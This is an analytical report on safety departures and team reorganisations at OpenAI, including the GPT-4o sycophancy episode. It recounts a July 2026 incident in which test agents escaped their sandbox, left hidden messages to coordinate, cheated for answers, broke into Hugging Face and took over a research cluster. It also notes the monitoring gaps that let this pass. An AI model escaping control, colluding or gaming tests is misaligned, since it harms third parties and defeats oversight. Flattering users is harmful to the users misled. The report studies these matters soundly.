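Adler's two complaints cover both halves of the safety field, safeguards and alignment. He had spent his career on safeguards, but he did not ask OpenAI to choose between the two, and he blamed competition between companies for both problems.

### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" and reports that he found it hard to ensure that principles guided what an organisation did. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that he planned to study poetry and that he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most".

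Sharma was unusually well placed to say whether safeguards and alignment competed for staff, because his team worked on both. But in the passages the two outlets quote, he does not name any project that lost out or anything that competed with it for resources. He was also worried about several connected crises, of which AI was one. His letter is therefore better evidence that he felt under pressure than of what caused the pressure. Neither outlet reports a reply from Anthropic.

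Zoë Hitzig published a much more specific complaint the same week. She resigned as a research scientist at OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she argued that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and careers, and that a business built on advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". She thought the company might already be eroding its principles to keep people using ChatGPT, which could make them more dependent on it. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company did not respond to ABC15's questions.

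Hitzig feared that OpenAI would put revenue ahead of protecting users. She compared the company to Facebook, where a trust-and-safety worker could have made nearly the same complaint. Her argument does not depend on whether OpenAI was spending too much or too little on alignment.

Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reports that OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned mode for adult conversations and raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation. The account shows that someone on the product side had been arguing against a launch, but it does not establish that OpenAI fired her for her objections.

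### Rosie Campbell under oath

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in May 2026 for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Her last team there, AGI readiness, studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According to the Piedmont Exedra, she said OpenAI became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. After Altman's return in 2023, she had also worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

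OpenAI told Campbell in late 2024 that it was closing her team. It offered members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. About half the team left, according to SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider report. Campbell told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without the kind of work her team and Superalignment had done.

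In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether she understood that developing AI took enormous amounts of compute, like the amounts the company got through its deals with Microsoft. She accepted that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint, because Superalignment's plan depended on a vast amount of compute that somebody had to pay for. Products use chips that could go to alignment research, but their revenue also helps to buy chips, and a company with no products might have had far fewer to share out.

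Campbell also conceded that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, and that she had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. She signed because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. These concessions show that she considered OpenAI better than the likely alternatives, which is not clear from her testimony for Musk alone. They do not contradict her account of what happened to the safety teams.

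The trial also covered a model that had bypassed a safety review, in India according to some reports. The main witness on this was Tasha McCauley, a former director. According to the New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, an employee asked her after a board meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the review had been "completely ignored".

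SarkariForms instead connects India with a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly said OpenAI's legal department did not think that model needed to go before the internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati described a similar incident in her sworn deposition, but its account of her testimony does not mention India. Altman had told her that the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and when asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. The reports may have combined two separate episodes. Altman told the court that he had not tried to deceive the directors, and he attributed the breakdown with them to misunderstandings.

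A skipped review is a problem for both kinds of safety staff, because a safety board can weigh the evidence about misuse or misalignment only if it reviews the model. These accounts include no report that either model hurt anyone, so the episode is evidence about OpenAI's procedures, not about any resulting harm.

### The departures of October 2026

Later complaints turned to iterative deployment, in which OpenAI releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. David Robinson, a safety employee who criticised this practice, resigned in October 2026, saying that the "time for trial and error is over" (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). His objection challenges OpenAI's view that releases help it prepare for more powerful models, because it concerns cases where the first serious mistake is too damaging to learn from.

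In the same period OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) also reports OpenAI's defence of the firings.

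In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors ongoing access, to preserve monitorability (people's ability to follow a model's reasoning), and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote warmly of an earlier culture in which staff could raise concerns and disagree openly. They feared losing the freedom to talk to one another and to outsiders, which would not appear in any budget.

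### Where the complaints point

The table sets out what each person thought was suffering and what they held responsible.

| Person | Work | What suffered | What they blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Alignment | Safety culture; compute for alignment | Products and the leaders' priorities |
| Brundage | AGI readiness | Freedom to publish and to study industry-wide questions | The constraints of a prominent company |
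| Adler | Product safety | Proof that products were safe; time to solve alignment | Competition between companies |
| Sharma | Safeguards research | "What matters most" | Pressures he did not specify |
| Hitzig | Research | Users' privacy and independence | Advertising and the pursuit of engagement |
| Campbell | AGI readiness | Long-term safety research | The shift to commercial products |
| Robinson | Safety | Protection before release | Iterative deployment |
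| Korbak and colleagues | Alignment and safety | Open discussion and work with outsiders | The firings and unclear rules |

Leike and Campbell blamed products, Hitzig blamed advertising, and Adler blamed the race between companies. None of the departing staff in the table blamed trust-and-safety work. Their accounts fit the first of the three claims, that products crowd out all safety work, much better than the second, that safeguards crowd out alignment.

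The absence of such complaints is only weak evidence against the second claim. A researcher who is refused chips may never find out who got them. Even one who knew the chips had gone to a filter for weapons requests might hesitate to say so, because the engineers who built it were colleagues doing useful work, and "shiny products" are easier to criticize.

People on the safeguards side complained of commercial pressure, as the first claim predicts, but their complaints differed from those of Leike's alignment team, which wanted chips. Adler and Beiermeister objected to particular products, or to releasing them before the company had shown that they were safe. The trust-and-safety staff whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed similarly complained that they lacked authority. An AI company could therefore fund its safeguards team generously and still overrule it, while its alignment researchers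 had the opposite problem. Johannes Heidecke also left the safeguards side in July 2026, Stan reported, but he is not known to have complained about resources.

OpenAI's statements have sometimes supported what departing staff said. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative's answer is weak evidence of what researchers do, but Altman's remark is stronger evidence because he influences what they work on.

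### How far to trust the people who left

People who resign over safety and then write about it are not typical of the staff. Kokotajlo thought his colleagues were "sort of individually giving up", but he could not speak for everyone who had left. He also told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Those who moved might describe the same reorganisation as a change of manager.

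Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff also had a strong reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that a non-disparagement clause in their exit agreements let the company take back vested equity, shares they had already earned, if they criticised it publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees also heard that they would lose the equity if they refused to sign. When the terms became public, Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork.

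The clause makes the record before May 2024 hard to interpret, since former employees would have said nothing whether they were content or afraid. The increase in complaints since then doesn't prove that conditions got worse, because some of it may come from people being freer to talk. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs or equity, so readers can't check what each was in a position to know.

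Money and careers can give staff reasons to criticize a company or to defend it. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, soon after he resigned. Todor Markov was one of twelve former OpenAI employees, including Adler and Campbell, who sought to support Musk's case in 2025. He told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, testified that his stake was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He also testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning whether a race to AGI was safe.

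Unlike staff who wrote resignation letters, witnesses at the trial testified under oath and could be questioned by the other side. But Musk's lawyers chose Campbell because her account helped them argue that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and they weren't trying to find out how it divided its chips. The judge also told both sides not to argue about the dangers of AI to humanity, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, so the court never decided whether safety had suffered.

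Those who stayed have spoken much less often, with some exceptions. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, taking a public position without resigning. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee, denied the departing staff's charge most directly. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he told the court, according to KTVU. He joined the board in August 2024, three months after Leike resigned, so he was not on it when executives were refusing Superalignment's requests for chips.

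## What followed when separate safety teams were merged into other groups

After Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team instead of appointing new leaders, and moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. It later broke up two more teams concerned with advanced AI, and in July 2026 it put its safety teams under a research executive. If safety work suffers when it loses a dedicated team, we should see some sign of that after each change.

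### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in the same month it merged its Superalignment team into other groups. According to The Information, the first members were Altman and three other directors, who together made up half the board. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to oversee the safety of his own launches until he left the committee that September.

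Preparedness, the team that tested for catastrophic risks, kept its name but lost two leaders in less than a year. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved the team's founder to another research role in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Candela announced that he had become an intern because he wanted to write code again after 11 years.

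In October 2024 OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, the team that Miles Brundage advised and Rosie Campbell belonged to. Brundage said the team's economic research would go to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) reports that he did not say where the other staff would go.

OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". It is unclear how much alignment research the company lost. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission, which is closer to internal advocacy than to research. But Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human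 values".

The largest change came in July 2026. In *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, Zeff (2026) reported for Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation meant to bring safety and research closer together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, now vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her.

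Glaese had previously been head of alignment, so on paper an alignment leader gained authority over the safeguards staff. One would expect the opposite if safeguards were crowding out alignment. But the title doesn't show how Glaese divided chips or staff between alignment and safeguards. The two kinds of work had already overlapped under Heidecke, whose job, according to Stan, covered model alignment, preparedness evaluations and safety rules used in training.

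### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told Engadget and Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still existed, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

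Both sides agree on much of the account, including that senior staff now look after separate subjects. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro is no longer head of preparedness and that this is the only change. Someone still held the post on 11 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Engadget apologised for its first version of the story, but the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated hers on 18 August.

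The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a team. Three specialists who report to the same head of safety could be a team or just three people with separate jobs. It would help to know whether they still meet to compare results, and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for the overall judgement.

The explanations for the change also differ. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had described it as streamlining before a stock market listing. Streamlining usually means using fewer people, but Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job.

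### Earlier cases at Microsoft and Meta

Other companies broke up safety teams before OpenAI did. In March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which helped product teams apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules. That November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to the group building its generative-AI products.

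OpenAI's changes look more like Meta's, since most of the staff were offered other work. But the Microsoft and Meta teams dealt mainly with fairness and the effects of products on people, and neither was an alignment team like Superalignment. Alignment researchers are therefore not the only people to have lost a separate team. This fits the claim that products crowd out all safety work better than the claim that safeguards crowd out alignment.

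### Integration or independence

People who favour integration want safety staff involved while a model is still in training. Someone who first sees a finished model can add a filter or ask for a delay, but undoing behaviour that training has already rewarded takes a lot of work. If a coding agent is learning to disable tests, for example, a safety researcher on the training team can change the reward that week.

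Chen also told staff that safety had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had much less time between releases. An outside team that needs three weeks to examine a model is little help if the model launches in two. Chen told Wired that he wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

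Separation can also create mistrust. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that keeping Superalignment separate might have been a problem all along, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude. Researchers who see the safety team as blocking their work have a reason to tell it less.

The argument for separation is that whoever judges a model should not also be responsible for finishing it. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety. If a worrying test result arrives just before a launch, she has to weigh it against a schedule that her own staff are trying to meet. Even if she is honest, she could interpret an ambiguous result more favorably.

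Safety rules leave plenty of room for such readings. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity risk, the lower of the two levels in its current Preparedness Framework. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, Fortune (2026) asked experts whether the models had reached "Critical", the upper level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the attack did not qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reports a more cautious view, that the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. Somebody has to choose between these interpretations, and the choice can delay a product.

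Critics also worry that specialists will miss risks that span their areas. Constantin objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Suppose an agent breaks into a computing cluster to run more copies of itself. The cybersecurity lead and the self-improvement lead might each assume the other was testing for this. Both report to Jain, who could catch the gap, but she also runs the rest of safety systems.

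A company can put safety researchers in its training teams and still have a separate group judge the result. OpenAI already does some of this through its safety advisory group and the board's committee. The mergers probably affected who prepares the evidence for these bodies more than who makes the final decision.

### Staff, publications and evaluations

Staff losses are the easiest outcome to see from outside. Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, but his estimate does not separate those who left because Superalignment closed from those who had already decided to go. About half of the AGI Readiness team left when it closed. All seven members of the Mission Alignment team got other jobs at OpenAI, but Achiam resigned about five months later.

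More people left around the time of the 2026 merger. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had joined less than a year earlier. David Robinson, who resigned that autumn, had led the safety systems transparency team, according to Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of other reports. But OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy within about a month, so the safety departures can't be attributed to the merger alone. Staff told the Financial Times of frustration and burnout, and one source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that people were not focused enough.

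Publications have continued. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026, and Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, on 9 November. The report on teenagers is ordinary trust-and-safety work, and Control Room would be useful against a misaligned agent. Neither is much evidence of how well longer-term research is going. Research also takes months to publish, so a paper published in the autumn may have been finished under the old structure.

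Evaluations have the same problem of delay. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored limited access. The post came out ten days after Wired reported the merger, so the old organisation almost certainly designed the tests that missed the problem. The merged organisation held back GPT-6.1 Astra that September, so it was still able to delay a model.

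### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident near any of these reorganisations happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents taking the test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding the test answers. An unreleased research model did most of the damage.

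The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The agents rarely gave up. They were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another in an internal software store, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there during the attack were among the 198. Some agents read the messages and refused to join in. Others had doubts until another agent told them to go ahead.

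The table sets the attack beside the reorganisation, using OpenAI's dates for the first and press reports for the second.

| Date in 2026 | The agents | The company |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others | |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5–8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild their message board | Security staff respond to an outage, rebuild the software store and allow testing to resume |
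| By 10 July | Agents find login credentials for Hugging Face | Safety teams move under Glaese; Heidecke tells staff he is leaving |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access | |
| 19–21 July | Agents gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert leads to an investigation; OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| End of July | | The Financial Times' date for the end of Preparedness |

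Whatever happened to Preparedness at the end of July can't have caused the attack, which was over by then. The July merger is also unlikely to have caused the agents' behaviour, since OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had been rising during a training run in May or June. But the merger could have distracted people from the warning signs, particularly if managers had been planning it for weeks. Wired did not report when the reorganisation began.

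The 2024 mergers are harder to rule out as a factor. If the Superalignment team had survived, it might have insisted on closer monitoring of internal tests, or been busy with something else.

A team saw the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but the people leading the response on 5 July did not understand what this meant. They rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Advocates of integration can argue that groups failed to share information, and advocates of a separate safety team can reply that collecting such warnings should have been somebody's main job. It is hard to choose between these arguments because OpenAI does not name the team that saw the messages in its post, or say whom that team reported to.

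OpenAI had also left some of its best protections switched off. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from the attack. In a later test, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

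This is close to what Stein-Perlman had feared a year earlier about models in internal use. It also somewhat supports the claim that safeguards work helps with misalignment, since protections built for customers would apparently have restrained the agents. The support is limited because OpenAI designed several of those protections with misaligned models in mind.

Similar incidents happened at companies that had not had a merger like OpenAI's. Anthropic reported agents that escaped test environments to cheat, according to The Decoder, and METR, which evaluates AI models, documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. So OpenAI's structure is unlikely to be the main reason agents behave this way, though it may have affected how long the company took to notice. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert that exposed the attack.

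### What would show that a merger mattered

Companies often reorganise because something is already going badly, so trouble that follows a merger may have started before it. While merging its teams, OpenAI also responded to the attack by pausing some training, keeping its largest planned run on hold, moving staff to security, safety and alignment, and using more computing power for monitoring. If it has fewer incidents next year, people could credit the merger for a drop caused by the pause or the extra monitoring. Paused models also have fewer chances to misbehave, so a fair comparison would count incidents per hour of agent work.

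A useful record would start well before the merger. For each warning, it would include the time, who saw the warning, whom they told, who had the power to stop the run, and how long they took to decide. It would also include each team's staff and chip counts by quarter, the evaluations unfinished at launch, and how often managers overruled an objection. Comparable figures from a company that did not reorganise in the same months would help separate the effect of the merger from that of changes in the models.

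METR has asked for part of this. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. It mainly wants to know why the models misbehaved and how training produced their "motives", so the investigators would need to ask about managers too. They would also need to cover a longer period than METR and Redwood Research did in the Hugging Face case. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that their investigation covered only 7 to 13 July. That left out the sighting in late May and the alert on 19 July.

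OpenAI's new procedures could supply some of the missing evidence. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, the responder is expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If OpenAI keeps and publishes its response times, outsiders could at least see whether warnings take less time than they did in May to reach someone with the power to act.

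## Sycophancy and emotional dependence: a problem that belonged to both kinds of team

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Alignment researchers had been studying sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, for several years. OpenAI put its safety teams under one research executive more than a year after the update.

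Sycophancy arises because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without improving. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that a researcher identified the risk in 2021. Anthropic began testing Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before the model's first public release. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Mrinank Sharma, who wrote the paper with colleagues, later led Anthropic's Safeguards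 Research Team and then resigned.

### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's post-mortem on its April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. To train a chat model, OpenAI first shows it good answers, then has it write its own and scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

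Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody decided that it should.

OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model then went through four kinds of check.

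| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Spot checks by expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on suicide and health | Scored among the best candidates |
| A/B test, comparing versions on a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

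OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mainly with misuse. The company also measured hallucination and deception, which are closer to alignment, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few testers, and it decided to launch the update. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

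OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and changed its rules. It said it would treat faults such as deception, hallucination and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. On paper, these changes brought faults in the model's own behaviour closer to misuse as grounds for stopping a launch.

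### Who objected and who decided

The testers' unease was more organised than it appears from the post-mortem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it came from Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone. Engineers had produced many candidate versions, and the one called HH internally did best with users, who were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior found that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

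That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Perhaps the testers used the word among themselves but wrote something vaguer in their formal feedback. If so, the people who approved the launch may have mistaken a safety complaint for one about style.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had come from consumer technology companies and had introduced regular measurement of how often people used the chatbot, a practice that was controversial inside OpenAI at first. The investigation does not establish who made the final decision, and it does not report any request for a delay from the safeguards or alignment teams. Model Behavior did not quite belong to either side, and a later OpenAI job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, places the personality and behaviour team under post-training.

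Withdrawing HH did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which Altman had also described as too sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the harm reported that spring and summer. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

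OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, the traditional concerns of trust and safety, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress. Altman and other executives learned of the strange conversations partly from users who emailed them in March to say the chatbot had revealed truths about the universe.

OpenAI staff had seen a version of this in 2020, when users of Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology, were falling in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the underlying model handled eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm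 to users had been foreseen.

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment in 2024, when its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might have caused this, or people who were already struggling might have turned to the chatbot more often.

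### Measuring distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published its fullest work on the subject, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, which they called taxonomies. They checked the guides with outside clinicians, trained the model on them, and measured what changed. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated real ones or gave advice. Willner had likened this kind of sorting by written policy to content moderation.

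The table gives the main results. The user numbers assume 800 million weekly users, the figure Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

| Measure | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
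| Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The user numbers can't be added together, because one person may show several signs. They also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been ill anyway. Even a small rate of detection errors can distort them. Suppose a detector examines a million users, of whom 700 show signs of psychosis or mania. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

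Clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated tests did. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate in the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of nearly 90%, while the clinicians' ratings showed a drop of 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the automated test compared it with the GPT-5 of August 2025 and used different conversations. Those differences may explain some of the gap, but OpenAI also used its taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it. A model can learn to satisfy a grading guide without becoming equally good at what the guide was meant to capture.

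The clinicians did not always agree with one another either. Their verdicts matched 71% to 77% of the time, and guessing would have produced 50% agreement if they had judged half the answers acceptable. More importantly, everyone was rating the model's responses, and nobody measured whether users recovered or spent more time with their friends.

Outside tests support the claim that the models improved. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. That month, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on its own set of long conversations. 404 Media reports that in April 2026 researchers tested five models on a user showing signs of delusion. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest and became more cautious as the conversation went on, while Grok 4.1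 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst.

OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks of self-harm and violence that emerge only gradually, and says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. A method developed for users in distress might then help another branch of safeguards work catch someone who spreads a weapons request over many innocent-looking messages. It is not yet known whether the method could also detect an agent drifting from its instructions.

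### Andrea Vallone's move to Anthropic

Andrea Vallone led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to emotional dependence and signs of mental illness. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she spent three years at the company, founded its Model Policy research team and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the reasoning models. She also co-wrote a paper on rule-based rewards, a way of training models using written rules. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI complaining that safety came second to products.

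Her work changed less than her teams' names suggest. A company needs a policy for how a model should answer a user who prefers it to their friends, and then has to train the model to follow that policy. The company could reasonably put the same researcher in either kind of team. The move shows that Leike's group valued her experience, but one career can't show how often such moves happen or what Anthropic's researchers learned from her.

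At Anthropic, the Safeguards team leads the work on users' wellbeing. It uses a classifier to offer helplines to people who may be suicidal. The company also tests for sycophancy with automated audits, in which one Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges and another grades the replies. Anthropic reports that its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions on these audits.

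Newer models did worse on a harder test, in which Anthropic had them continue older conversations where Claude might already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Anthropic had tested for sycophancy for years and had Safeguards staff leading on wellbeing, but it still had to choose between warmth and candour, and would have to however it arranged its teams.

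### The state lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company and Altman of suppressing internal safety warnings. Its complaint also cites the GPT-4o episode and, according to PPC Land, treats sycophancy as a designed feature. The post-mortem supports the narrower charge that OpenAI chose to reward users' approval and released the model despite its testers' doubts, not that it set out to make the model sycophantic.

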